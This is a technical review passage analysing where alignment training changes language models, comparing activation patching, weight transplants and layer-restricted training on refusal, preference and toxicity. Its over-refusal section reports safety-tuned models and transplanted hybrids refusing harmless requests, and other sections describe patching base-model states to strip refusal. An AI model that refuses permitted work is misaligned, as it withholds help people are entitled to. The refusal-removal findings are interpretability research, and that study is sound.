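The task was to recall which object a text had placed in which box. Llama-7B got 66 percent of the questions right, and a version fine-tuned on arithmetic got 82 percent. Some attention heads fetch the object's name, and copying only their outputs from the fine-tuned model into Llama-7B raised its score to the fine-tuned model's level. But earlier heads pass these heads the object's position, and patching the earlier heads also raised the score. The fetching heads may therefore have received better input, so the result doesn't prove that training changed them.

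Replacing the entire residual stream at layer $\ell$, at every token position, has a simpler interpretation. The recipient's earlier layers then have no influence on the output. As Sharma and Trivedi (2026) point out in *Representational Inertia*, the result is the same as running a hybrid network with the donor's layers up to $\ell$ and the recipient's layers after it. With $D_i$ for the donor's layers and $R_i$ for the recipient's, the hybrid computes

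$$R_L\circ\dots\circ R_{\ell+1}\circ D_\ell\circ\dots\circ D_1 .$$

A patch at layer 20 therefore tests the first twenty layers together. If $E_\ell$ is the effect of patching at layer $\ell$, the difference $E_\ell-E_{\ell-1}$ is the effect of switching layer $\ell$ alone from recipient to donor, with donor layers before it and recipient layers after it. In the four-layer toy network, the patching effects are 0, 3, 3 and 3, so the differences are 0, 3, 0 and 0, which correctly identify layer 2.

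After the last layer, the recipient contributes only its final normalisation and unembedding, so the profile should end with $E_L$ equal to nearly the whole difference between the two models.

### Moving weights

A weight transplant changes the recipient before it runs. *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models* describes the operation with a mask $\gamma$, which is 1 for every parameter to copy and 0 for the rest:

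$$\theta_{\text{hybrid}}=\gamma\odot\theta_{\text{donor}}+(1-\gamma)\odot\theta_{\text{recipient}} .$$

The 2023 paper calls this model grafting. A transplanted layer works on whatever state the recipient supplies, so it brings none of the donor's earlier computation. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026), which moved attention heads from a late training checkpoint into an early one, therefore distinguishes copying a head's output from copying its weights. The first tests whether the output is sufficient, and the second tests whether what the head has learned is sufficient inside the earlier network.

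The direction of a swap matters too. According to *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), patching a working state into a failing run tests whether that state is sufficient, and patching a failing state into a working run tests whether the working state is necessary. The toy network gives different answers in its two versions:

| Swap | Training changed layer 2 only | Training changed layers 2 and 4 |
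|---|---|---|
| Trained state into base model | "Sorry" from layer 2 | "Sorry" only at layer 4 |
| Base state into trained model | "Sure" from layer 2 | "Sure" from layer 2 |
| One trained layer into base model | Layer 2 gives "Sorry" | No layer gives "Sorry" |

In the second version, the trained state after layer 2 is necessary for the refusal but not sufficient, because the base model's layer 4 can't use it.

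### Different answers from the same models

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, tried both kinds of swap on the same base and instruction-tuned Llama models. They found a direction in the residual stream that separates prompts containing an instruction, such as to answer in capital letters, from the same prompts without it. Then they replaced either the activation or the weights of one attention head or MLP neuron $c$ in the base model. With $F$ for the cosine similarity between a model's state and the instruction direction, the score is the share of the gap between the models that the swap closes:

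$$E(c)=\mathbb E_x\left[\frac{F_{\text{swapped}}(x)-F_{\text{base}}(x)}{F_{\text{tuned}}(x)-F_{\text{base}}(x)}\right].$$

For the capital-letters task in Llama-3.2-3B, activation swaps identified mainly heads in the middle layers. Weight swaps identified neurons in much shallower layers, and the two lists had little overlap. Disabling the top heads badly damaged the tuned model's performance, but restoring them in the base model recovered little of it, while restoring the shallow neurons recovered much more.

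A plausible explanation is that the heads collect what the neurons write. To test this, Sun and colleagues traced the neurons that supply each of the twenty top heads. On average across six tasks, these neurons overlapped by about 35 percent with those identified by the weight swaps, which only partly supports the explanation. The neuron rankings also rely on a linear approximation, which matched 80 percent of the top neurons from exact swaps in the 3-billion-parameter model but only 49 percent in a 13-billion-parameter one.

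### A preference peak in the middle of Llama-3.2-1B

In *Alignment is Localized*, Archie Chaudhury compares Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers, with Meta's instruction-tuned version. The test set is 80 pairs of human-ranked responses from an Anthropic dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness. For a prompt $x$ with a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected one $y^-$, the measure is

$$m=\log p(y^+\mid x)-\log p(y^-\mid x).$$

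Patching the tuned model's states into the base model raised $m$ most at layer 8 and had little effect at early and late layers. Patching only the four largest components of the tuned states gave a mean effect of 161.6, compared with 160.3 for the full states. Chaudhury concludes that preference alignment is low-rank and passes through a bottleneck in the middle layers.

The small effect at the late layers casts doubt on this conclusion. If the patch replaced the whole stream, its effect at the last layer should be nearly the full difference between the models. A small effect there would mean that the tuned model prefers the better responses only slightly more than the base model does, and that the layer-8 hybrid prefers them more than either model. The patch may instead have covered only some token positions. Late patches would then show little effect because few layers remain to carry it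 to other positions. Chaudhury doesn't specify the positions, so the peak can't be attributed to the weights at or before layer 8.

The reverse experiment, which patched base states into the tuned model, also weakens the idea of a bottleneck. The patch changed little, which Chaudhury takes as evidence that alignment information flows in one direction. But a bottleneck should be necessary as well as sufficient, and if the tuned model keeps its preferences without its own layer-8 state, its later layers must be able to supply them.

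The regression meant to confirm the peak is weak evidence for it. It uses LASSO, a method that sets weak coefficients to zero, to predict the patching effect from the distance between the two models' states at each layer. Only layer 8 had a nonzero coefficient, −0.18, which means the effect was smaller when the models' states at that layer were further apart. The zeros at other layers are also weak evidence, because distances at neighbouring layers tend to rise and fall together, and LASSO often keeps one of several related predictors and drops the rest.

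The text gives the four components' share of the variance as about 15 percent, but the accompanying table gives 0.986. If four components with 15 percent of the variance reproduce the effect, alignment may depend on a few directions. If they contain 98.6 percent, it is much less surprising that they work nearly as well as the full state. The table is also for layer 9 instead of layer 8, although this could be the same layer counted from one instead of zero.

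It is also unclear which training the experiment measures. A figure labels the tuned checkpoint "DPO", while the methods section describes it as supervised fine-tuning. Either way, the released model learned general instruction following as well as human preferences.

In another test, patching in the tuned model's states from the preferred response favoured that response, and patching in its states from the rejected response had the opposite effect. These states contain information about the response itself, so the base model's own states might have the same effects. Random and self-patching controls had almost no effect, which helps rule out coding errors, but they don't address this possibility. Because the evidence comes from one small model pair and 80 examples, the layer-8 peak is a reasonable hypothesis to test elsewhere rather than an established location.

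### How far the base model's state must reach

Sharma and Trivedi patched in the opposite direction, from base to aligned, in six pairs of models. They replaced the state at every position of the prompt and the reply, then counted refusals of 100 harmful requests, leaving out incoherent replies. The refusal rate fell halfway to the base model's rate at very different depths:

| Aligned model | Relative depth of the patch |
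|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.31 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.31 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.35 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.75 |
| Tülu 3 8B, after SFT | 0.88 |

Training may not have installed refusal at these depths. A patch at layer $\ell$ can remove a behaviour either because the relevant changes lie in the first $\ell$ layers or because the later layers, as changed by training, can't use the base model's state. The latter happens in the second version of the toy network. Sharma and Trivedi therefore also gave the base model the aligned model's early layers. In Qwen2.5-7B and Tülu 3, this installed refusal by about the same layer at which the first kind of patch removed it. But for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, no number of aligned early layers produced the full aligned rate in Llama-2-7B or Tülu 3.

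The exact layers are uncertain by several positions. A relative depth of 0.88 corresponds to layer 28 in Tülu 3, but the paper's test in both directions puts the change at layer 22, and its control experiments use layer 21.

The controls show that the aligned model responds to the content of the base model's state. At layer 10 of Llama-2-7B, the patch reduced refusals from 97 to 28 percent of all replies, although 38 percent of replies became incoherent. Random noise of the same size left refusals at 98 percent. Base states from unrelated text produced almost only gibberish.

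A separate experiment shows that the depth can depend on the training method. Sharma and Trivedi taught Llama-3.1-8B to refuse using the same sets of examples, with either LoRA or full fine-tuning. The LoRA models lost half of their learned refusals when patched at layers 12 to 20 of 32. The fully fine-tuned models either never lost half or lost them only when patched at layer 30 or 31, mostly because they produced incoherent text. A difference in depth between two released models may therefore come from the training recipe, even if both learned the same behaviour.

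### States at particular tokens

Patching every position at once doesn't show which tokens matter. When Sharma and Trivedi patched only the prompt, Llama-2-7B kept refusing no matter which depth they patched, so its own processing of the reply was enough to produce the refusal.

Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, separated the two parts of the text in another way. When a model writes, attention uses stored vectors, called keys and values, from the tokens it has already processed. Loos and Eberle had each model write a reply using the other's stored vectors. They tested 12 LoRA fine-tunes of each of three instruction-tuned models.

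The fine-tuned model's stored vectors were often enough to make the original model answer in German or refuse harmless requests. Giving the fine-tuned model the original model's vectors mostly removed these behaviors. Skills such as extracting data into a fixed format generally didn't transfer, so they depended on the changed weights while the model wrote the answer. Much of the transfer came from a few tokens in the system prompt and chat template, which were the same in every training example. The fine-tuned refusal depended mainly on how the model processed the prompt, whereas refusal in Llama-2-7B survived without the aligned model's prompt states. Loos and Eberle found that their fine-tuned models relied less on the stored vectors after full fine-tuning or training at higher learning rates.

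### Transplanting refusal

In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) moved weights instead of states. One donor was RealSafe-R1-7B, a 28-layer model made by safety-training the recipient, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The other was a safety-trained 32-layer Llama 3.1 model.

The DeepSeek pair isolates safety training fairly well, because the recipient had already learned to reason and answer questions. The Llama comparison is less clear because Zong and colleagues name Llama-3.1-8B as the recipient but describe the donor as trained from its instruction-tuned version. If the recipient was the pretrained model, the transplant also carried over the effects of ordinary instruction tuning.

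They selected up to 30 prompts from each of three sets of harmful requests, keeping only prompts that the donor refused and the recipient answered. The table gives the number of refusals out of 30 after each transplant:

| Weights from the aligned model | DeepSeek pair: TwinPrompt | SGXSTest | AdvBench | Llama pair: TwinPrompt | SGXSTest | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All attention | 5 | 2 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
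| All MLP | 19 | 17 | 27 | 21 | 4 | 17 |
| First half of layers | 8 | 11 | 10 | 18 | 2 | 10 |
| Second half of layers | 9 | 11 | 18 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Middle five layers | 8 | 2 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Copying MLP weights transferred more refusals than copying attention weights in all six comparisons. In a later check on 100 new prompts with the DeepSeek pair, MLP weights produced 61 refusals and attention weights produced 8. This is the paper's strongest result, but the MLP matrices contain about four times as many parameters as the attention matrices in the Llama architecture and about seven times as many in the Qwen architecture. Copying equal numbers of parameters would show how much of the MLP advantage comes from size.

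### Layers 8 to 11

Zong and colleagues then divided the MLP weights into blocks of four layers and transplanted one block at a time:

| Layers, counted from 0 | DeepSeek pair: TwinPrompt | SGXSTest | AdvBench | Llama pair: TwinPrompt | SGXSTest | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4–7 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 8–11 | 7 | 3 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 12–15 | 6 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
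| 16–19 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20–23 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 24–27 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 28–31 | – | – | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |

They also ran a greedy search for each pair and prompt set. It starts with no aligned blocks and repeatedly adds the aligned block that produces the most refusals. Layers 8 to 11 were added first in all six searches, which is the main evidence that refusal is concentrated there.

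In four searches, layers 8 to 11 beat the next block by only one prompt. On SGXSTest, they tied with four other blocks in the DeepSeek pair, and every block scored zero in the Llama pair. Zong and colleagues broke ties by counting safe answers that weren't explicit refusals.

The paper's results show that random variation can be larger than these leads. The models sampled their answers at a temperature of 0.6, so the same network can answer the same prompt differently each time. Zong and colleagues followed three greedy orders on a fourth set of 30 prompts. For the DeepSeek pair, all three orders give the same network once all seven MLP blocks are in place, yet the refusal counts were 3, 3 and 6.

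Layers 8 to 11 would still be unlikely to rank first six times by pure chance, and they also led in the 100-prompt check, with 13 refusals. But layers 20 to 23 were close behind with 11. In the same check, transplanting the first half of the network, which includes layers 8 to 11, gave 24 refusals, while transplanting the second half gave 44. Layers 8 to 11 may have a slight advantage in the DeepSeek pair, but most of the transferable refusal isn't confined to them.

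Swapping single layers doesn't narrow the location much further. In the DeepSeek pair, swapping layer 8 alone produced 3, 5 and 6 refusals on the three prompt sets, the most of any layer in the block. Adding layer 10 raised the first count to 7 but lowered the second to 0. Either the layers interact very differently on different prompts, or the samples are too small for this level of detail.

### Why the effects don't add up

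In the Llama pair, transplanting the eight blocks one at a time produced 3 refusals in total on TwinPrompt, while transplanting them together produced 21. On AdvBench, the counts were 1 and 17. These differences are too large to attribute to sampling noise.

Because of a threshold, transplanting several blocks could change the answer when transplanting one doesn't, even if the blocks work independently. Suppose the recipient favours answering by 5 logits, and each of eight blocks shifts the margin by 1 towards refusing. No single block changes the answer, but any six do. Alternatively, one block may need information that another writes, as layer 4 needs layer 2 in the toy network. Refusal counts don't distinguish between these explanations, but measuring the logit margin after each transplant could. Zhou's crossing of early states with late layers tests directly for dependence between blocks.

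Sharma and Trivedi found a similar pattern when removing refusal. Replacing one, two or four consecutive layers of the aligned Llama-2-7B with base layers left the refusal rate at 94 percent or higher, wherever they made the swap. Replacing eight layers, from the third to the tenth, reduced it to 33 percent. Testing one layer at a time would have missed this region.

Zong and colleagues emphasise another kind of non-additivity, in which adding an aligned block reduces the number of refusals. This happened at some point in five of their six searches. On TwinPrompt, for example, the DeepSeek hybrid went from 24 refusals with six blocks to 19 with all seven. A threshold can't explain this drop if every block pushes towards refusal.

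Chance can explain at least part of the fall. At each step, the search picks the combination that scores best and reports its score on the same prompts, so luck tends to inflate the result. The last step has only one possible combination, so its score isn't inflated in this way. In the 100-prompt check, the fall was only from 64 to 61. The evidence that aligned blocks work together is much stronger than the evidence that adding some of them reduces refusal.

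### Imported over-refusal

The MLP transplant also made the DeepSeek model refuse harmless requests. The model refused 11 of 30 on TwinPrompt and 33 of 100 in the larger check, compared with 0 and 2 after the attention transplant. The donor already had this fault, as *RealSafe-R1* (2025) reports substantially more refusals of both safe and unsafe prompts than in the original DeepSeek models.

The prompt selection exaggerates these rates. Zong and colleagues kept only harmless prompts that the donor refused and the recipient answered, so 33 percent is the share of the donor's mistakes that the transplant reproduced, not how often the hybrid would refuse ordinary requests. They selected the harmful prompts the same way. In the Llama pair, the MLP transplant caused no over-refusals on TwinPrompt, but only five harmless prompts had passed the filter.

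Using fewer blocks helped only partly. On TwinPrompt, the six-block DeepSeek hybrid gave 24 correct refusals and 9 mistaken ones, while the hybrid with only layers 8 to 11 gave 7 correct refusals and no mistaken ones. In this pair, no transplant restored most of the donor's refusals without also adding some over-refusal.

### Two different middles

Both Chaudhury and Zong and colleagues place their results in the middle of the network, but they mean different depths. Both count layers from zero, so the numbers need to be raised by one to give relative depths:

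| Study | Layers, counted from 1 | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|
| Chaudhury, Llama-3.2-1B | 9 of 16 | 0.56 |
| Zong and colleagues, DeepSeek pair | 9–12 of 28 | 0.32–0.43 |
| Zong and colleagues, Llama pair | 9–12 of 32 | 0.28–0.38 |

In the larger Llama model, a relative depth of 0.56 is layer 18. Transplanting the MLP block that contains that layer produced no refusals on any of the three prompt sets, and neither did transplanting all the weights of the middle five layers.

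The two studies can both be right, because Chaudhury moved states and measured preferences between responses, while Zong and colleagues moved weights and measured refusals. A state at relative depth 0.56 already includes everything written by the changed weights at 0.3 to 0.4. Within single model pairs, Sun and colleagues also located shallower components with weight swaps than with activation swaps.

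## Whether a change at one depth works on its own

Much of the research on where alignment training acts relies on the same inference: an effect appears at layer $k$, so the learned mechanism is at layer $k$. The inference needs several assumptions that papers rarely state:

- The layer where a measurement detects the effect is the layer that training changed.
- The change at that layer works without the other changes that training made.
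- If an edit at that layer produces the behaviour, an edit elsewhere would not.
- When researchers remove a layer, the other layers carry on as before, so the damage equals the layer's contribution.

The assumption about measurement already fails in the four-layer toy network, where training changes only layer 2 but the decoded prediction changes at layer 4. Testing the other assumptions requires experiments on real models.

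### Two early states and two late stacks

In *Same Targets, Different Computation*, Zhou tests whether a learned late change works without the early ones. The test cuts a base model $B$ and a model trained from it, the descendant $D$, at the same layer. $U_B$ and $U_D$ are the states that reach the cut in each model, and $L_B$ and $L_D$ are the late stacks after it. Zhou runs all four combinations and measures the logit margin

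$$Y(U,L)=\mathrm{logit}_{U,L}(t^+)-\mathrm{logit}_{U,L}(t^-).$$

To choose the two tokens, Zhou lets both models continue the same prompt until their top predictions first differ. The descendant's choice there is $t^+$ and the base model's is $t^-$. Replacing the base late stack with the trained one then has two effects, one after each early state:

$$\Delta_B=Y(U_B,L_D)-Y(U_B,L_B),\qquad \Delta_D=Y(U_D,L_D)-Y(U_D,L_B).$$

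Their difference, $C=\Delta_D-\Delta_B$, is positive if the trained late stack has more effect after the trained early layers than after the base ones.

In the toy network, with the cut after layer 2, "Sorry" is $t^+$ and "Sure" is $t^-$. The last row adds a third version, in which training makes layer 4 write 3 to "Sorry" on every input:

| Training changed | $Y(U_B,L_B)$ | $Y(U_B,L_D)$ | $Y(U_D,L_B)$ | $Y(U_D,L_D)$ | $\Delta_B$ | $\Delta_D$ | $C$ |
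|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 2 only | −1.5 | −1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Layers 2 and 4 | −1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Layer 4 only | −1.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

$C$ is zero both when the late stack produces the whole effect and when it produces none of it, so it needs to be read together with $\Delta_B$, and Zhou recommends reporting both. Rearranging the four terms of $C$ gives the same number for the effect of replacing the early state, so a positive $C$ means that the early and late changes depend on each other.

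### Instruction-tuned models and a maths model

Zhou ran the test on five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, cutting each model at about 60 percent of its depth. On average, the trained late stack raised the margin by 2.439 logits when it received states from its own model's early layers, but by only 0.759, less than a third as much, when it received states from the base model's early layers. The difference, $C$, averaged 1.680 and was positive in every pair, ranging from 1.25 in Llama-3.1-8B to 2.53 in Mistral-7B.

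The effect on the top token also depends on the states the late stack receives. Replacing the late stack changed the top token about equally often after base states (48.6 percent of cases) and trained states (52.9 percent). But the new top token matched the instruction-tuned model's own choice in only 22.3 percent of cases after base states, compared with 51.3 percent after trained states. This means that more than half of the changes after base states led to some other token.

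Instruction tuning does not have to produce this much dependence, and other kinds of training can produce none. Zhou compared seven models trained from Llama-3.1-8B on the same 1,400 prompts, with the cut at layer 19 of 32:

| Model | $C$ (logits) |
|---|---|
| OpenMath2 | −0.54 |
| Tülu 3, after SFT | 0.46 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 1.39 |
| Meta's instruction-tuned version | 1.57 |
| Hermes-3 | 1.65 |
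| Tülu 3, after DPO | 1.73 |
| Tülu 3, final | 2.20 |

OpenMath2, which was fine-tuned on mathematics, is the clearest exception. On maths prompts, its late stack raised the margin by 3.43 logits when given the base model's states and by 3.28 when given its own, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. A large late effect therefore doesn't have to depend on trained early layers.

Across the three Tülu checkpoints, most of the dependence seems to have arisen during DPO. But the checkpoints first diverge from the base model at different positions and over different tokens, so part of the increase may come from differences in what Zhou scored at each stage.

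Zhou also continued pretraining the same base model on code or biomedical text. Both runs improved predictions in their domain by almost 5 percent, yet $C$ on the common prompts was −0.002 and 0.018. Further training alone evidently doesn't create the dependence, although the late stacks may have learned nothing that mattered for those prompts, which would also give a $C$ of zero. On biomedical prompts, the biomedical model's $C$ rose to 0.28.

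### Identical responses, different requests

To find out what causes the dependence, Zhou trained pairs of LoRA models on the same source problems and target responses, for the same number of updates. Both models in a pair learned to answer in four formats: plain text, JSON, XML and reversed. The only difference was that one model received ordinary instructions for the format, while the other received an arbitrary code such as "::DAX::" and had to learn what it meant.

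| Base model | $C$ with ordinary instructions (three seeds) | $C$ with codes (three seeds) | Average increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.83, 0.37, 1.58 | 3.88, 9.87, 5.71 | 5.56 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −4.55, −6.22, −3.82 | −2.45, −2.50, 2.91 | 4.18 |

The codes increased $C$ in all six comparisons, although every model used the requested format at least 99.8 percent of the time. Zhou tentatively suggests that the base model's early layers already represent a request for JSON, so a trained late stack can use their states directly. The base model doesn't represent the meaning of a new code, so the early layers have to learn to interpret it.

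The size of the increase is less certain than its direction. Zhou first chose $t^-$ separately for each model in a pair, found that the choices matched in only 2 of 468 cases, and switched to a shared $t^-$ before pooling the results. Scoring the target token alone requires no $t^-$, and gives an increase of 4.13 logits for Llama and 2.15 for Qwen, though Qwen's confidence interval starts at 0.06.

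The negative values in Llama mean that the trained late stack adds more when it runs on the base model's states than on its own model's states. One would expect this if the trained early layers had already made part of the same change. Early and late changes can therefore duplicate each other as well as depend on each other, and the balance between duplication and dependence can shift even when the training responses are identical.

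### Limits of hybrid networks

Zhou's checks rule out several technical explanations for the results in the five released pairs. Rotating one model's states to match the other's left $C$ almost unchanged (1.609 before and 1.615 after), so a simple difference in coordinates can't explain the results. Using the base model's unembedding instead of the trained model's also made little difference. But measuring at first disagreements exaggerates the effect, since $C$ at randomly chosen later disagreements was 56 percent as large.

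The choice of cut matters more. Averaged over the five pairs, $C$ was 1.80 with the cut at half depth, 1.15 at 80 percent and 0.34 when the late stack was only the final block. It was positive in every pair at every cut, but no single depth stands out as where the dependence begins. OpenMath2's independent late stack is a block of 13 layers, so the result doesn't show that any one of them would work alone.

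A harder problem is that neither late stack ever trained on the other model's states, so the hybrids may just work badly. Some of Sharma and Trivedi's hybrids, for example, wrote many incoherent replies. Suppose both of Zhou's hybrids were so confused that they favoured neither token. Their margins would be zero, which gives

$$\Delta_B=-Y(U_B,L_B),\qquad \Delta_D=Y(U_D,L_D).$$

$C$ would then be positive whenever the trained model's margin for its preferred token was larger than the base model's margin for its own. Post-training tends to widen these margins, as Huang and colleagues found at each stage of Tülu 3. Even OpenMath2's two nearly equal effects could mean only that the two complete models had similar margins.

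The four separate margins would distinguish these cases, because a late stack that works independently should make the hybrid with base states prefer $t^+$. The differences alone can't show whether it does. When given base states, the trained late stack sometimes ranks its own model's token first. This suggests that the hybrids aren't completely confused, but confusion could still account for part of $C$.

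Zhou presents $C$ as a local measure of next-token predictions, not a test of whether a hybrid could write whole replies. $C$ also provides little evidence about refusal in particular, since only about 75 of the 600 prompts used for the five pairs were harmful requests.

### Small offsets spread over many layers

An earlier study gives a concrete case where the visible effect and the changed weights are in different layers. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, used DPO to make GPT-2 medium and Llama-2-7B produce less toxic text. They treated each MLP block as a sum over its neurons,

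$$\mathrm{MLP}(x)=\sum_i m_i v_i,\qquad m_i=\sigma(k_i\cdot x).$$

Each neuron has a fixed output vector $v_i$. Its activation $m_i$ is a nonlinear function $\sigma$ of how well the incoming state $x$ matches another fixed vector, $k_i$.

The team trained a linear classifier to recognise toxic text from the last layer's states, then selected the 128 neurons whose output vectors aligned best with the classifier. Many of these vectors raise the scores of insults and swear words. Subtracting one of them from GPT-2's final state lowered the average toxicity of its continuations from 0.453 to 0.305.

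DPO lowered toxicity further, to 0.208, but left these vectors almost unchanged. Every weight vector and matrix had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original. The toxic neurons activated less because the residual stream reaching them had shifted by a small, consistent offset, away from the states that activate them. Someone using the logit lens would see later MLP layers promote a swear word less than before and might conclude that training had altered those layers.

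Lee and colleagues traced the offset to many neurons in earlier MLP blocks. Most of these neurons are nearly inactive on the test prompts, and GPT-2's activation function gives such neurons slightly negative values. Training moved their output vectors in the direction opposite to the offset, so multiplying by a negative activation produces a small contribution along the offset. Together, these contributions are enough to bypass the toxic neurons.

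The evidence for the source of the offset is a match in direction. An intervention that copies only the changed early MLP weights into the original model would be a stronger test. The pattern also differed in Llama-2, whose MLP blocks multiply each neuron's activation by a gate. DPO reduced both factors for the toxic neurons.

Other researchers had found that fine-tuning on synthetic tasks adds "wrappers" in late layers. Lee and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that DPO differs because it penalises departures from the original model, which favours many small changes over a few large ones.

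### What later work found about toxicity

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, measured how much of the improvement comes from quieter toxic neurons. Lee is also a co-author of this paper. The team set the activations of chosen neurons in the original model to their average values after DPO and left everything else alone. These are the resulting toxicity scores:

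| Model | Original | After DPO | 256 toxic neurons patched | Four groups patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 |

The toxic neurons account for 24 percent of DPO's effect in GPT-2 and 2 to 16 percent in the other models. Lee and colleagues were right that DPO leaves the toxic vectors in place, but bypassing them explains only a small part of that effect.

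Yang and colleagues attribute most of the reduction in toxicity to four groups of neurons, defined by whether a neuron's output vector points towards or away from toxicity and whether its activation was positive or negative before DPO. Together, the groups contain every neuron that contributed less to toxicity after training, which is more than half of all MLP neurons, so it is unsurprising that patching them has a large effect. In GPT-2 and Mistral, patching them reduces toxicity more than DPO does, presumably because the patch leaves out the neurons whose contribution to toxicity DPO increased. The result shows that the change is widely distributed, but it doesn't show that the four groups are separate mechanisms.

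The distribution across layers is less clear. The net change in written toxicity was negligible in roughly the first ten layers and grew towards the output. But Yang and colleagues measured it along a direction they had found in the last layer. Their measurement would therefore almost entirely miss an early change that only later layers convert into that direction, including the kind of offset that Lee and colleagues described.

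### Training only some layers

Another way to test localisation is to restrict training to certain depths and see whether it still works. If training works at any one of several depths, success at one of them can't show where unrestricted training made its changes.

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *Adding Alignment Control to Language Models*, inserted one extra layer before the first and trained only that layer with DPO. The new layer starts as a copy of the first layer with its output matrices set to zero, so at first it passes the token vectors through unchanged. They also tried training only the first or last few existing layers. These are the win rates for Llama-3.1-8B on two tests of chat quality:

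| Layers trained with DPO | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 3.1% | 3.6% |
| All | 20.2% | 26.2% |
| One added before the first | 20.5% | 24.4% |
| First layer | 14.9% | 24.8% |
| First three layers | 16.4% | 25.3% |
| Last layer | 4.0% | 8.2% |
| Last three layers | 4.1% | 10.4% |

A single layer at the bottom can thus match or nearly match DPO on the whole network, but a layer at the top can't, at least with these settings. Zhu and colleagues tuned the training settings for full DPO and for the added layer but used one fixed setting for the other four placements, so the last layers might do somewhat better with tuning. As with SFT, the last layers are also at a disadvantage because few or no layers follow them.

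In Qwen2.5-7B, the added layer matched full DPO on both of these tests but did worse on the second turn of a conversation. It scored 6.70 out of 10 there, compared with 7.80 for full DPO and 7.01 for the SFT model.

*Hierarchical Alignment* found a different pattern when it confined LoRA to blocks of neighbouring layers. It trained eight overlapping blocks in each of two models, with three seeds per block. In the 28-layer Qwen2.5-7B, training layers 0 to 8 gave a loss of 0.692 on held-out preference data. DPO starts at a loss of about 0.693, so the model had learned almost nothing. The loss was lowest, at 0.675, for layers 13 to 21. In the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B, it was lowest for layers 6 to 16, at 0.656.

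Zhu and colleagues, by contrast, succeeded at the very bottom of the network. The studies differ in their data and measures of success, but the type of update may matter most. Zhu and colleagues trained all the weights in a layer, while *Hierarchical Alignment* trained only small additions to the attention matrices. The depths where preference training can succeed may therefore depend on which weights it changes.

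A middle block also had a lower loss than a LoRA adapter with the same number of parameters spread over all layers, by 0.0086 in Qwen and 0.0057 in Llama. As with SFT, concentrating a fixed number of parameters in the middle layers seems to help the training objective. Judgments of the responses were less consistent. In Llama, an AI judge preferred the spread-out adapter's responses to the middle block's. In Qwen, one of three AI judges clearly preferred the middle block's responses, and the other two found no clear difference.

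In *The Anatomy of Alignment*, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) show how far loss and behaviour can diverge. They froze Gemma-2-2B-it and used a sparse autoencoder, which expresses a state as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. They trained a small adapter to amplify or suppress those features at a single layer. Of layers 6, 12, 18 and 24, layer 12 gave the lowest preference loss. After longer training at that layer, the loss was 2.58, compared with 6.99 for the original model and 2.19 after fine-tuning all the weights.

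Steering one middle layer brings the preference loss close to that of full training, but a low loss doesn't show that a layer can support aligned behaviour. The steered model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 8.5 to 1.0 percent, and the 9-billion-parameter version's fell from 34.7 to 0.2 percent. Most of the improvement in loss came from features for style and formatting. In the smaller model, switching off the adapter's changes to these features raised the loss to 5.12, while switching off its changes to features related to ethics, safety and honesty raised it only to 2.63.

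### Which layers an unrestricted adapter uses

*Hierarchical Alignment* includes an experiment that addresses ordinary training more directly. The paper trained LoRA on all layers, then kept the adapter in only one third of the network and measured how much of the improvement in loss remained:

| Third kept | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 16% | 50% |
| Middle | 77% | 65% |
| Late | 29% | 13% |

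When training could change every layer, the middle third contributed the most to the objective in both models. The shares add up to 121 percent in one model and 127 percent in the other, so the effects of the thirds partly overlap. This resembles the negative values of $C$ in Zhou's LoRA models and differs from the strong mutual dependence in the released instruction-tuned models.

Once again, response quality seems to depend on different layers. Removing the early third of Llama's adapter lowered an AI judge's overall score by 0.46 on a 1-to-5 scale, while removing the middle third had no clear effect. The experiment also doesn't test changes to the MLP weights, because LoRA didn't train them here. In Zong and colleagues' experiments, transplanting the MLP weights transferred far more refusals than transplanting the attention weights.

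### Successful edits as evidence of location

Researchers studying factual knowledge found the same problem earlier. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared where a model seems to store a fact with where an edit can change it. The researchers located facts with causal tracing, which adds noise to a sentence's subject so that the model no longer completes the sentence correctly, restores the original states at a few neighbouring layers, and measures how much of the correct answer's probability returns. They changed facts with ROME, which alters one matrix in a single MLP block.

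"Does Localization Inform Editing?" reports tests on 652 facts in GPT-J, which has 28 layers. If edits worked best where a fact is stored, the causal tracing result for a layer should help predict how well an edit there succeeds. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8 percent. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, the correlation between tracing results and edit success was slightly negative.

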